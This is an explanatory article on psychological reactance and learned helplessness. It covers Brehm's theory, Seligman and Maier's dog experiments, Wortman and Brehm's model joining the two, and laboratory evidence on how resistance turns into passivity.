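# Reactance and helplessness: how people respond when their freedom is taken away

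## What are psychological reactance and learned helplessness?

Psychological reactance and learned helplessness are two responses to losing control. Reactance is the motivation to regain a freedom that has been threatened or taken away. In learned helplessness, people or animals exposed to outcomes that are equally likely whatever they do later try less and have difficulty learning that their actions can work. The American social psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in a 1966 book. A year later, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, showed that a lack of control over electric shocks could make dogs helpless.

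The two theories developed separately. Brehm's came out of research on how people deal with conflicting beliefs, and psychologists have tested it mostly on people choosing between things or reading persuasive messages. Seligman and Maier developed theirs while studying animal learning. As a result, studies of the two theories seldom measure the same thing, or measure it at the same point after the loss of freedom.

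### Reactance

In Brehm's theory, a freedom is a specific thing a person believes they can do, think or choose, now or later, such as parking on a certain street, quitting a job or holding an unpopular opinion. According to *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), the person has to know about the option and feel capable of taking it. So someone who never thought they could travel abroad loses no freedom, in Brehm's sense, when a government forbids it, and the theory predicts no reactance, however bad the ban is.

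A threat to a freedom makes an option harder to take without removing it, as even pushy advice can. An elimination removes the option altogether, as a ban does. Neither has to be hostile. A favour can arouse reactance if it comes with pressure to return it. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) also counts impersonal obstacles and a person's own decisions, since choosing one option means giving up the others.

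The strength of reactance depends on whether the person believed they had the freedom, how much it matters to them, how severe the threat is, and what the threat implies about other freedoms. A landlord who bans a tenant's dog has removed one option, but the tenant may well wonder whether overnight guests will be banned next. If the landlord explains that a child upstairs has a dangerous allergy, the ban implies much less about future restrictions and should arouse less reactance. Experiments support the effect of severity fairly well. The evidence is weaker for Brehm's claim that reactance also grows with the share of a person's freedoms under threat. Rosenberg and colleagues cite only one early study that supported it and one that did not.

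The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues report that when the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who were suddenly under age drank more. People who cannot do the thing themselves may encourage others to do it, or get some satisfaction from watching others do it. They also get angry, and become hostile towards whoever imposed the restriction or belittle that person.

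The lost option may also become more attractive. In the classic example, Brehm, Stires and colleagues (1966, *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative*) had students rate several phonograph records. They told some students that they could choose one to keep at a later session, and told others that they would be given one. At the later session, some students in each group learned that a record they had liked only moderately had not arrived. Everyone then rated the records again. Students who had expected to choose tended to like the missing record more than before, and students who had expected no choice did not. Scarcity alone cannot explain the difference, because the record was missing for both groups but only the first had lost the freedom to choose it.

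Outside the laboratory, reactance can appear mainly as a lower opinion of the replacement. Mazis (1975) studied consumers after a ban on phosphate detergents, which forced some of them to give up their usual brand. Those consumers judged the no-phosphate products less effective than did people who could keep their brand. Their opinion of the banned product did not rise much, so a study that looked only for a growing desire for the lost option would have missed most of the reaction.

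Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, use research on how people mentally connect actions with goals to explain why forbidden things become more attractive. They assume that an action's connections share a limited total strength. If an action serves one goal and harms another, the harm makes its connection to the first goal feel stronger. For example, chocolate ice cream seems more certain to bring pleasure because it ruins a diet. By the same reasoning, a teenager finds a drug more tempting because it breaks a rule that the teenager also cares about keeping. This explanation fits drugs better than records, because the students wanted a record more when it failed to arrive, even though it didn't conflict with any other goal.

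### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects, such as a higher rating for a missing record. In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen disagreed. They gave people health messages and asked whether the message had threatened their freedom to choose or tried to pressure them, and how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt. The readers then wrote down whatever came to mind, and independent raters counted the negative thoughts. Dillard and Shen compared several statistical models of how these reactions led to people's attitudes, and the best one treated anger and negative thoughts as a single blend. According to Steindl and colleagues, a later meta-analysis of 20 studies reached the same result, and this blend is still the usual measure of reactance as a passing state.

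Psychologists also measure reactance as a lasting trait, most often with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which asks people whether they agree with statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". In a 2024 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only in people who scored high on the trait. Critics say such scales explain little and may just pick up people who are often in a bad mood.

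According to the theory, a person first perceives a threat to a freedom and then experiences reactance. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this order in a web experiment with 955 participants and found more support for it than for the logical alternatives. Participants imagined responding to someone who hinted at a problem without openly asking for advice. Those who thought the person could have controlled the problem felt a greater threat to their own freedom and more reactance, and they gave worse advice. The result is good evidence for the order of the steps, but the situation was mild, so it offers little evidence about serious losses. The same is true of much of the recent literature, which is about messages. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reported for a psychology news site on a new synthesis of that work, which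 again found that forceful wording makes readers feel that their freedom is threatened and makes them less likely to be persuaded.

A more basic worry is that these measures capture anger and counterarguments, which are not motivations, while Brehm defined reactance as a motivation. Schumpe and Leander conclude that the motivational part of the theory remains largely an assumption. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know whether people will resist. Suppose a city closes a local park. One resident is furious and complains about it at dinner every night but does nothing else. Another stays calm and hires a lawyer. A questionnaire about anger and negative thoughts would give the first resident the higher score, though the second is the one working to get the park back.

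Some researchers have tried to measure the motivation more directly. In experiments that Steindl and colleagues describe, people imagined that someone had refused to let them view a flat they might have rented. Their heart rate rose at once if the refusal seemed illegitimate, and after a delay if it came with good reasons. Recordings of brain activity showed a pattern over the left frontal area that researchers associate with wanting to move towards something, which fits a motivation to regain freedom. But anger tends to go with the same pattern, so the recordings do not cleanly separate a person who wants their freedom back from one who is only annoyed. In LMU's *measuring psychological reactance in a changing world*, a group in Munich has been developing a questionnaire that is meant to cover the motivation as well, plus a separate list of 17 items on what people actually do. The group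 describes its results so far as preliminary and has not yet fully validated the questionnaire.

### Learned helplessness

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave control an exact definition. Take the probability of an outcome if a person does something, and compare it with the probability of the same outcome if they don't. If the two differ, the person has some control. If they are equal for everything the person could do, the outcome is uncontrollable. Suppose that someone is listening to an unpleasant noise, and the only thing they can do is press a button:

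- P(noise stops | press) = 0.5 and P(noise stops | no press) = 0.2. Pressing helps, so the person has some control.
- P(noise stops | press) = 0.5 and P(noise stops | no press) = 0.5. Pressing changes nothing, so the noise is uncontrollable.

In both cases the noise stops after half of the presses, so a person can tell the two cases apart only by also noticing what happens when they don't press. If the noise stops only when nobody touches the button, the person still has complete control over it, because they can stop it by sitting still.

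This definition also covers good outcomes. Maier and Seligman discuss pigeons that received food whatever they did. These birds were later slower to learn to peck a key for food than birds that had earned their food by pressing a treadle. Critics replied that the first group might have picked up a habit of standing next to the food hopper, and that pecking was a poor test of whether an animal learns that its actions bring rewards. A second experimenter swapped the tasks, making treadle pressing the final test, and unearned food still slowed learning. The effect was larger when the birds had to press three times for each portion of food. Maier and Seligman considered this evidence suggestive, and warned that many of the experiments on how far helplessness spreads had other possible explanations.

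Most of the research used unpleasant events such as electric shocks. An animal that gives up after uncontrollable shocks might be reacting to the lack of control or just to the shocks. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated these explanations using three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group hung in a harness and received 64 shocks, each of which they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. On each trial, dogs in the second group received a shock as long as the first group's average for that trial, but pressing the panel had no effect. Psychologists call this a "yoked" group because other animals' behaviour determines what happens to it. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

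A day later, each dog went into a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. Each dog had ten trials. In each trial, the lights dimmed and a shock began ten seconds later. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier during those ten seconds, or escape it by jumping after it began. If the dog hadn't jumped after 60 seconds, the trial ended.

| Earlier experience | Mean time to jump | Mean failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
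|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Yoked shocks the dog could not stop | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

Dogs that had controlled their shocks did about as well as dogs that had received none, so the shocks themselves did not cause the passivity. Seligman and Maier retested the six worst yoked dogs a week later, and five still failed on every trial. The experiment was small and possibly biased, because the experimenters dropped two dogs from the first group that never learned to use the panel. One of the two was later tested in the box and escaped normally. The basic result held up in a larger number of animals. Maier and Seligman report that of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly two thirds failed to learn to escape. The other third behaved like ordinary dogs, with none in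 between. About 5% of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn.

According to Seligman and Maier, the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did in the harness made any difference, and wrongly expected the same in the box. A second experiment in the same paper supports this. Dogs that learned to escape in the box before receiving inescapable shocks in the harness did not become helpless. They also pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience, so having had control made them struggle more once they lost it.

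The expectation seems to affect learning as well as effort. A yoked dog would sometimes jump the barrier, end the shock, and then sit through the next one. A dog without earlier shocks usually learned to escape after one success. Maier and Seligman report something similar in students who unscrambled words that all followed the same hidden pattern. Among students who were not depressed, those who had first heard a noise they could not stop solved an average of 6.9 words in a row before they caught on. The average was 4.5 for those who had been able to stop the noise and 3.7 for those who had heard none.

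### Helplessness in people

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the dog experiment for 96 students at the University of Portland, using a loud tone instead of shocks. One group could stop the tone with a button. A second group heard it 30 times and had a button that did nothing, although the instructions said there was a way to stop the tone. A third group skipped this stage. All three groups then used a different device, on which sliding a knob to the correct side stopped the tone. Students in the second group failed to stop it on over 50% of trials, compared with 13% for the first group and 11% for the third.

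Hiroto did not yoke the groups, that is, match how long they heard the tone. Students with the useless button heard five seconds of tone per trial, and those with the working button heard 1.4 seconds on average. The difference in later performance could therefore come partly from hearing more noise. Hiroto replied that both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, at 3.55 and 3.66 on a seven-point scale. This makes the noise explanation less likely but does not rule it out, as yoking would have.

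Expectations made a difference here too. Hiroto had picked students with strong views on whether people control what happens to them. Those who put outcomes down to luck or other people avoided the tone 3.1 times in 18 trials, while those who believed in their own control avoided it 6.2 times. The instructions for the knob task made about as much difference. Students avoided the tone 3.2 times when told the task was a guessing game and 6.1 times when told it depended on skill. While the button was still useless, students who believed in their own control pressed it a median of 21 times, compared with 5.5 for those who credited luck or other people.

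Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, fixed the yoking problem and asked how far helplessness spreads. They ran four experiments at once with 96 students, eight in each group. Some students first heard a tone they could not stop. Others worked on puzzles with no solution, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule whatever they answered. Then the students had to either stop a tone with the sliding knob or unscramble words, both of which were possible.

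| First task, with no control | Second task, with control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Tone | Worse performance |
| Puzzles | Tone | Worse performance |
| Tone | Scrambled words | Worse performance |
| Puzzles | Scrambled words | No significant effect at first; worse after a fourth unsolvable puzzle |

The two middle rows matter most. A bad habit learned with a button should not make it harder to unscramble words, so something more general must have carried over. In the third experiment, however, the tone made students slower and made them fail more often, but did not significantly delay their discovery of the pattern in the words. And since the students knew that both tasks belonged to one study, Hiroto and Seligman could not say whether any helplessness extended beyond the laboratory.

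In the questionnaires, students who had no control rated the first task as much more frustrating than the other students did (4.5 against 2.2 on average), but reported trying just as hard in both tasks. Neither answer fits easily with the idea that they simply gave up. They may have stopped trying without noticing, or may not have wanted to admit it. Or the main damage may have been to their ability to see what worked. The performance scores can't show which explanation is right.

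### Opposite predictions

Reactance theory and helplessness theory make opposite predictions about a student in Hiroto's laboratory who is told there is a way to stop a tone, then finds that the button doesn't work. According to Brehm's theory, the student has lost a freedom and should get angry, want silence more than before and press harder. Seligman and Maier's theory predicts that the student will learn that pressing is pointless, press less and do worse at whatever comes next. The two predictions can't both be right for the same person at the same time.

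Both theories could be right at different times. The students in the record study lost one option, once, and rated the records shortly afterwards, whereas the subjects in the helplessness experiments failed 30, 45 or 64 times before they were tested. The yoked dogs in the 1967 experiment showed both responses, pressing their panels at first and typically stopping after about 30 shocks. In 1975, Camille Wortman and Brehm proposed that reactance comes first and helplessness follows if the loss of control continues.

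## How did Wortman and Brehm join the two theories?

By 1975, experiments on helplessness in people had produced contradictory results. Some students did worse after uncontrollable noise or unsolvable puzzles, as Hiroto's had, but others did better. *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness* (Hejka, 1994) describes a 1972 experiment in which Thornton and Jacobs told students that they could do nothing to avoid a series of shocks. The students then scored higher on a mental ability test than they had before the shocks. In a 1975 book chapter, Wortman and Brehm argued that both kinds of result could come from one process, which researchers had observed at different points.

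### Freedom and control

To combine the two theories, Wortman and Brehm had to connect freedom with control, but a person can have freedom without control. Someone buying a lottery ticket is free to pick any number, but the choice doesn't affect their chance of winning. According to the review article *Choice freedom*, being free to choose can make people feel that a decision was their own without making them feel any mastery over the result.

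Wortman and Brehm connected the two theories through people's expectations of control. A student who believes that pressing a button will stop a noise has a freedom in Brehm's sense, and loses it if the button doesn't work. An uncontrollable outcome therefore arouses reactance only in people who expected to control it.

Brehm originally developed reactance theory to explain certain effects of social influence, and it concerns specific freedoms. Many helplessness researchers assumed more broadly that people want control in general. Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) report in *Changing the World and Changing the Self* that Jack Brehm and Sharon Brehm, in their 1981 book on reactance, doubted that people have a general motive to seek control or that control is always desirable. Rothbaum and colleagues thought there was considerable evidence for a general motive, but agreed that the question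 needed much more research.

The two views make different predictions. Airline passengers, for example, have no control over the plane and never expected any. If people want control for its own sake, flying should arouse some resistance in most passengers. If only specific freedoms matter, it should arouse none, except perhaps in an off-duty pilot, who is used to having control. The 1975 model is closer to the second view, because in it reactance depends on having expected control.

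### The sequence

Hejka and Kaur (2023), in *Targets’ Coping Responses to Workplace Bullying*, describe the model in similar ways:

1. A person expects to be able to bring about an outcome and cares about it.
2. The person tries and fails.
3. The failure arouses reactance. The person tries harder, wants the outcome more, and may become hostile towards whoever is in the way.
4. The failures continue, and the person's expectation of control falls.
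5. Once that expectation is low enough, the person becomes helpless and stops trying.

Failure therefore makes the person want to resist, but it also weakens the belief that resisting can work. Because reactance depends on that belief, the resistance eventually ends even if nobody punishes it or offers anything in exchange.

Three variables determine how this goes for a particular person: expectation of control, the amount of exposure to uncontrollable outcomes, and importance.

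Expectation of control decides whether the person resists at all. It should also affect how long the resistance lasts, since someone who starts out confident needs more failures to lose hope. Wortman and Brehm's theory doesn't say how many failures it takes, but a simple calculation shows how expectation and exposure could work together. Suppose that if people have control, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and that if they don't, no attempt ever succeeds. Someone who starts with a probability *p* of having control, and who reasons correctly, will after *n* failures in a row believe that

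P(control | *n* failures) = *p* × 0.8ⁿ / (*p* × 0.8ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

| Failures in a row | Person who starts 90% sure of having control | Person who starts 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | 75% | 8% |
| 10 | 49% | 3% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.3% |

The confident person needs about 16 failures to become as doubtful as the other person was at the start. The result also depends on how often attempts work for people who have control. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, the confident person would still be 76% sure of having control after 20 failures. So someone appealing to a slow bureaucracy could reasonably keep trying much longer than a student pressing a button. Real people do not update their beliefs this neatly, but the example shows why the switch point, the moment when resistance gives way to another response, need not come after a fixed number of failures.

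Wortman and Brehm predicted that the more an outcome matters to people, the more reactance they feel when they lose it, and the more helpless they become if the loss continues. They would therefore try harder at first for an important outcome than for a trivial one, but later try less. This reversal is the model's most distinctive prediction, because reactance theory alone covers only the greater initial effort, and the original helplessness theory gave importance no particular role.

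The second part is also rather odd. People usually put more effort into a small chance of something valuable than into the same chance of something trivial. A parent with a 5% chance of getting a sick child into a drug trial will keep phoning the hospital, but hardly anyone would do that for a 5% chance of a free mug. So importance should increase effort late in the sequence too. The prediction is easier to defend if helplessness includes low mood and worse performance at other things. The parent might still be phoning about the trial while falling behind at work and neglecting friends. Importance would then seem to increase or reduce effort depending on which activity a researcher measured.

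### Three people facing the same loss

Imagine a warehouse that stops letting its staff swap shifts. Employees can still ask, but the manager refuses every request, whatever the reason.

Ruth has swapped shifts for years and needs to collect her son from school, so she expected to have control over her shifts and cares about it. According to the model, she will argue with the manager, write to head office, urge her colleagues to complain, and want her old hours more than before. After many refusals, she will stop trying. If her helplessness is strong enough, she may not ask even when a new manager would agree, or she may get one swap and put it down to luck.

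Omar wants different hours just as much, but all his previous jobs had fixed shifts, and it never occurred to him that an employee could change them. He has lost no freedom in Brehm's sense, so he should feel no reactance. He may be unhappy about his hours, but he is passive from the first day. Each refusal he hears about only confirms his belief that employees can't change their shifts.

Lena could always swap shifts too, but she lives alone nearby and doesn't mind when she works. She may be mildly annoyed and ask once. Because she rarely asks, she is rarely refused, and she may go on believing she could get a swap if she needed one. The model predicts that she will resist little and show little helplessness afterwards.

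Six months later, none of them is complaining, but for different reasons. Ruth has learned that asking is useless, Omar always thought so, and Lena has no reason to ask. The manager may conclude from their silence that everyone has accepted the rule. If the company brought swaps back, Lena would probably use them the next time she had a wedding to go to. Omar would have to be convinced that the offer was real. Ruth might need to see several requests succeed.

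Omar's case shows that people can be passive without ever having resisted. Hiroto's experiment fits this, since students did worse at the knob task if they thought it was a guessing game. But Jensen (1978) seems to disagree in *Learned Helplessness in a Social Situation*, concluding that uncontrollable noise impaired people only if they first believed they could control it. Jensen based this on several earlier experiments, in which students who had been led to expect control did worse after uncontrollable noise than students who heard the same noise without that expectation.

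Both findings can be right because they concern different comparisons. Omar makes less effort than Ruth at the start, but the refusals hardly change him, while Ruth's effort falls a lot. A researcher who compared them in the first week would find Omar more passive, but one who measured how much each had changed after six months would find Ruth more affected. In her own experiment, Jensen varied what 88 female students believed about their control over bursts of noise, then had them proofread a manuscript. The experiment produced only weak evidence of helplessness, apparently because many students did not believe the instructions, so it could not settle the matter.

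Kaur used the model to predict how junior university staff respond to bullying, combining it with a well-known list of four responses to a bad situation at work:

| | Little exposure to uncontrollable treatment | Much exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong motivation to have control** | Speak up | Leave |
| **Weak motivation to have control** | Wait and hope things improve | Put in less effort |

Ruth would move along the top row. The bottom row describes people who stay passive but gradually change from patient to careless. Kaur found that bullied junior staff in Punjab tended to put in less effort. But the study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show whether these people had spoken up first and given up later.

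Quitting a job is hard to place in a sequence from resistance to helplessness. Kaur treats it as an active response in one passage and as a result of helplessness in another. Someone who quits has given up on changing the job but has taken control of where they work. If Ruth finds an employer with flexible hours, she has regained the freedom that mattered to her. A study that followed only those who stayed at the warehouse would not include her.

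### What would count against the model

Some evidence that seems to support the model would fit helplessness theory equally well. In a chapter on coping with controllable and uncontrollable events, the sociologist Peggy Thoits points out that both theories predict that people who see a bad event as controllable will try to solve the problem. Finding that they do therefore doesn't favor either theory. To distinguish the two, researchers need to look at effort just after the first failures. Wortman and Brehm predict that it will increase then if the person expected control and cares about the outcome, whereas helplessness theory gives no reason for it to increase.

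Evidence that such people showed no early rise in effort, or kept trying just as hard after realizing that nothing worked, would count against the model. So would evidence that prior expectations made no difference, so that people like Omar fought as hard as people like Ruth. Thornton and Jacobs's experiment fits the model poorly for this reason, although psychologists have cited it as support because the students' performance improved. The experimenters had told those students that they could do nothing about the shocks, and people who expect no control should feel no reactance. Perhaps, as some psychologists have suggested, the students cared about doing well on an intelligence test, but that explanation doesn't involve the loss of control.

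The model does not specify when the switch point comes, so a supporter can explain away many unwelcome results. They can argue that a study ended too soon if effort only rose, or started measuring too late if effort only fell. This makes results like those of *Personal control in organizations*, a dissertation that used the model, hard to interpret. It compared different levels of exposure to uncontrollable outcomes and did not confirm its hypotheses about how people would react, but its results fit ordinary helplessness theory. These results count against Wortman and Brehm only if the lowest level was mild enough that people still expected control. A fair test needs several levels of exposure, beginning with a very small one. In *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, for example, Mikulincer (1988) compared the effects of one unsolvable problem with those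 of four.

Poor performance is also ambiguous. According to Hejka, Wortman and Brehm suggested that some students who looked helpless might have been showing reactance, by being hostile or uncooperative. A student who is angry with the experimenter may deliberately do badly on the next task and get the same score as one who has given up. This is a reasonable objection to the older experiments, but it makes the model harder to refute. If good performance counts as reactance, and bad performance can count as either reactance or helplessness, no score can contradict the model. Researchers would have to decide in advance how to tell the two apart, for instance by also recording anger and how often people try.

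### Klinger, Bowlby and Robertson

Other psychologists had described sequences in which protest comes before passivity. Also in 1975, Eric Klinger published a theory of how people respond when they cannot get something they have committed to pursuing. They first put in more effort (invigoration), then become aggressive, then depressed, and finally recover. The first two stages resemble reactance and the third resembles helplessness, but Wortman and Brehm's sequence has no recovery stage.

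The two theories therefore differ on how Ruth could recover. A helpless person needs to find out that trying can work, and nothing in the 1975 sequence guarantees that she will. In Klinger's theory, depression is a normal part of letting go of a goal, so Ruth could recover without getting her shifts back, because she would eventually want them less and become interested in other things. Both theories predict that she will stop complaining about the shifts. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to look at the rest of her life and see whether she was taking up new projects or had become passive there too.

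The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby and the social worker James Robertson had described a similar sequence in the 1950s. They studied young children who were separated from their parents in hospitals and residential nurseries, when many hospitals severely limited visits. At first the children protested, crying loudly, shaking their cots and watching the door for their mother. After some days they fell into despair and became quiet and withdrawn, which staff often mistook for settling in. In the last stage, detachment, the children ate, played and accepted care from the nurses, but when their mother came back they might turn away or treat her almost as a stranger.

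Bowlby and Robertson thought that detachment showed damage to the child's bond with the mother, although it can look like Klinger's recovery because the child is active and cheerful again. Their observations are only partly about control. Crying had usually brought the mother and now did not, but the child had also lost the mother herself, was in a strange place and was often ill. The sequence therefore supports the idea that protest can come before withdrawal, but does not show that a falling expectation of control causes the change.

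Wortman later doubted that people go through loss in a standard order. *The Myths of Coping With Loss* (Wortman and Silver, 1989) reviewed research on people who had been bereaved or paralysed. Most stage theories ended with some kind of adjustment, which Klinger called recovery and Bowlby, in his later work on grief, called reorganization. The studies showed at least three common patterns. Some people were very distressed at first and then improved, as the theories predicted, some never became very distressed, and others remained distressed for years. In one study of 99 widows, 32 had low distress a month after the death, and 94% of those still had low distress two years later. In related research on widows, 38% were highly distressed after one year and 26% after two.

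These studies measured distress after irreversible losses, so they do not directly test whether people try harder before giving up, but they do show that a typical sequence can be misleading. Rothbaum and colleagues likewise called the evidence that protest comes before passivity "far from clear-cut", and suspected that people often go back and forth between trying to change a situation and adjusting to it.

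Wortman and Brehm predict that a person's effort will rise and then fall, but average effort can follow that course even when no individual's does. Suppose that half the people in a study try harder after the first week and keep it up, while the other half carry on as before for a month and then give up completely. Average effort would rise after the first week and fall after a month.

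## Do laboratory experiments show resistance first and passivity later?

Laboratory experimenters usually give different groups of people different amounts of failure, then give everyone the same solvable task. Wortman and Brehm predicted that, on average, people who failed a little would do better on that task than people who didn't fail, and people who failed a lot would do worse. To see one person move from resistance to passivity, a researcher would have to keep measuring that person's effort as the failures accumulated.

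Many of these experiments used the kind of puzzle that Hiroto and Seligman gave their students. In each problem, which takes a few minutes, a student looks at a series of cards, each with two patterns that differ in features such as letter, size and colour. The student tries to work out which feature the experimenter has chosen. In the unsolvable version, the experimenter has not chosen any feature, so the student's final answer is always wrong.

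### One failure or several

In *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance*, Roth and Kubal (1975) gave some of their 63 undergraduate participants one unsolvable problem and others three. Those who had failed one problem tended to do better on a later task, and those who had failed three tended to do worse.

Roth and Kubal also made the problems seem more important to some students than to others. This allowed them to test the model's prediction about importance. According to Hejka, half of it came true:

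| | After one unsolvable problem | After three |
|---|---|---|
| What importance should do, according to the model | Increase the improvement | Increase the impairment |
| What it did | Reduced the improvement | Increased the impairment |

Anxiety explains both results more simply than the idea that students who cared more went through the model's sequence faster and were already past their peak after one problem. Wortman and Brehm's account of the sequence gives no reason why caring should make people lose hope sooner. A student who thinks a puzzle measures something important worries after failing it, and the worry interferes with the next task straight away. Other experiments fit this explanation. Samuel, Baynes and Sabeh (1978) found worse performance when a task seemed important and better performance when it did not, and Lavelle, Metalsky and Coyne (1979) found that failure harmed test-anxious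 students more.

Roth and Kubal's groups were also small. With 63 students divided between two amounts of failure and two levels of importance, they cannot have averaged more than 16 people. So it matters whether others found the same thing. Thane and Nancy Pittman (1979, 1980) did, in two papers comparing a small number of unsolvable problems with a larger number, and so did Mikulincer, Kedem and Zilkha-Segal (1989). Other researchers did not. The papers on this type of problem that Hejka lists in his review divide like this:

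| Unsolvable problems | Later performance improved | No clear change | Later performance got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 4 papers | 3 papers | None |
| Three to six | None | 4 papers | 10 papers |

One paper counts twice in the bottom row because its results differed between conditions. The results in that row are fairly good evidence that repeated failure impairs later performance. But only the early rise supports Wortman and Brehm's theory over ordinary helplessness theory, and it appeared in just over half of the papers that could have shown it.

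Counting papers is a crude method because small experiments often miss real effects and journals are more likely to publish a rise than no change. The true support for the model could therefore be stronger or weaker than the count of four out of seven. A meta-analysis, which pools the numbers from many experiments, would be more informative. Villanova and Peterson did one on human helplessness experiments in 1991 but did not publish it. An overall average could still hide the early rise. If a little failure helps people and a lot harms them, combining the two kinds of experiment would show a smaller harm and no benefit.

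The switch point cannot be identified from the number of problems either. Three were enough to impair Roth and Kubal's students, but Hiroto and Seligman's students did worse at unscrambling words only after a fourth. Bihm, McWhirter and Kidda (1982) gave people six and found no impairment.

The dissertation *Personal control in organizations* did not confirm the model's predictions, but it may not have tested them. The experiment copied a procedure that had produced both reactance and helplessness for other researchers, but the groups didn't differ in how much control they expected over the next task. If falling expectations drive the whole sequence from reactance to helplessness, the experiment never started it. The author suspected that the failures had been too weak, or that the next task was too different from the first.

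### The people who react most

Mario Mikulincer's 1988 experiment, *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, gives some reason to doubt that average performance rises and falls only because different people react at different stages. Mikulincer sorted undergraduates into three groups: those who mostly blamed themselves for bad events, those who mostly blamed circumstances or other people, and those with no clear tendency. He then gave each student zero, one, or four unsolvable problems.

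After failing one problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than those who blamed outside causes, and they did better on the next task. After failing four, they felt more incompetent than the others and did worse. Because the self-blamers differed from the others at both stages, the results suggest that the rise and fall in performance did not come from different kinds of people.

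The better scores came with hostility and the worse ones with a feeling of incompetence, as the model predicts. This is probably the best laboratory evidence for the sequence, but it compares different students after different amounts of failure, so it doesn't show anyone switching from resistance to passivity.

Self-blame would increase both reactions because people who blame their own mistakes still believe that someone who did the task properly would succeed. Like Ruth in the warehouse, they still expect to have control, and they can lose that expectation. After several more failures, they may decide that they lack the ability, which is harder to fix than a mistake. A student who blames a badly designed puzzle expected less control from the start.

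Since Mikulincer did not assign people to blame themselves, some other trait that goes with self-blame might have caused the difference. Dyck, Vallentyne and Breen (1979) avoided this problem. According to Hejka, they had students search for concealed figures, then led some to think they had done badly because they were incompetent and others because the task was hard. The students who thought they were incompetent persisted longer than the others at a tracing task after 12 problems, but gave up sooner after 25. Persistence is also a more direct measure of what the model describes than a test score is. But the reversal took 25 problems here and only four in Mikulincer's experiment, which is another sign that the switch point depends heavily on the task.

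Joel Brockner and colleagues (1983) tested the model by comparing people who differed in self-esteem and self-consciousness. People with low self-esteem tended to do better than others after a small amount of failure and worse after a large amount. This again suggests that failure affects some people more, both when it helps their performance and when it harms it. It fits less well with the idea that confidence produces resistance, because people with low self-esteem would not obviously expect control. Perhaps failure upsets them more, and being a little upset helps performance while being very upset harms it.

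### Energy after an uncontrollable noise

Modern researchers have looked more directly at the first few minutes. Greenaway, Storrs and colleagues (2015), in *Loss of control stimulates approach motivation*, played unpleasant sounds through headphones to 104 female psychology students. Half heard the sounds at random intervals, while the others started each sound by pressing the space bar. Both groups heard the same number of sounds. In a pilot test with 52 people, those who could not start the sounds felt less in control but did not find the sounds significantly more unpleasant.

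A few minutes later, the students rated how energized, powerful, capable and competitive they felt on a scale from 0 to 9. Those without control averaged 5.17 and those with control averaged 4.52. The difference is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which means a random student without control would report more energy than a random student with control about 61% of the time. The students without control also reported slightly more motivation to achieve their goals in life (6.81 against 6.32), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

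In a second experiment, with 110 students in the final analysis, Greenaway and colleagues tested whether bodily arousal caused this feeling. Everyone swallowed three inert tablets. The experimenters told half of the students that the tablets would do nothing and told the rest to expect a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing. Students who expected no effect again felt more energetic after uncontrollable sounds than after controllable ones (4.27 against 3.43 on a seven-point scale). Among those who could attribute their arousal to the tablets, control made no difference. So losing control seems to arouse people, and they feel energized and ready to act unless they have another explanation for the arousal.

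This is evidence only for the start of the sequence. Greenaway and colleagues expect the energy to fade if people keep failing to regain control, but they did not test that. They also had no neutral group, so the difference could mean that having control over the noise made people more relaxed than usual. Their results for aggression, and for a perceptual task that some psychologists use as a sign of wanting to move towards something, did not replicate consistently. The evidence of energy came from self-reports, which are a weak basis for predicting what people would do. The key results were also close to the conventional cut-off for significance (p = 0.044 in the first experiment and p = 0.046 for the effect of the tablets), and results like that often shrink when someone repeats the study.

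This energy is also hard to treat as reactance. The students who heard random sounds had no key to press and little reason to expect one, so, like Omar, they had no freedom to lose in Brehm's sense. If they became more energetic anyway, the result fits better with the view that people want control in general.

### What a better score means

Many experiments measure reactance by how well people do on a task unrelated to the freedom they lost. For example, a student fails at a card puzzle and then does unusually well at unscrambling words. If a worker stacked boxes faster after her manager refused to let her swap a shift, we wouldn't call that an attempt to get the shift back. Likewise, unscrambling words can't restore whatever freedom the student lost with the cards. At most, it offers a chance to feel competent again.

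Several other processes could raise the score. People who have just lost control tend to think more carefully, according to research that Greenaway and colleagues cite, and careful thought helps with puzzles. Practice can also make people more persistent. Eisenberger and colleagues found in the early 1980s that people who had worked on more problems, or on harder ones, were more persistent at a later task. This effect doesn't require anger or a wish to regain anything, although the added persistence tended to diminish once people had failed repeatedly and been told that success was impossible.

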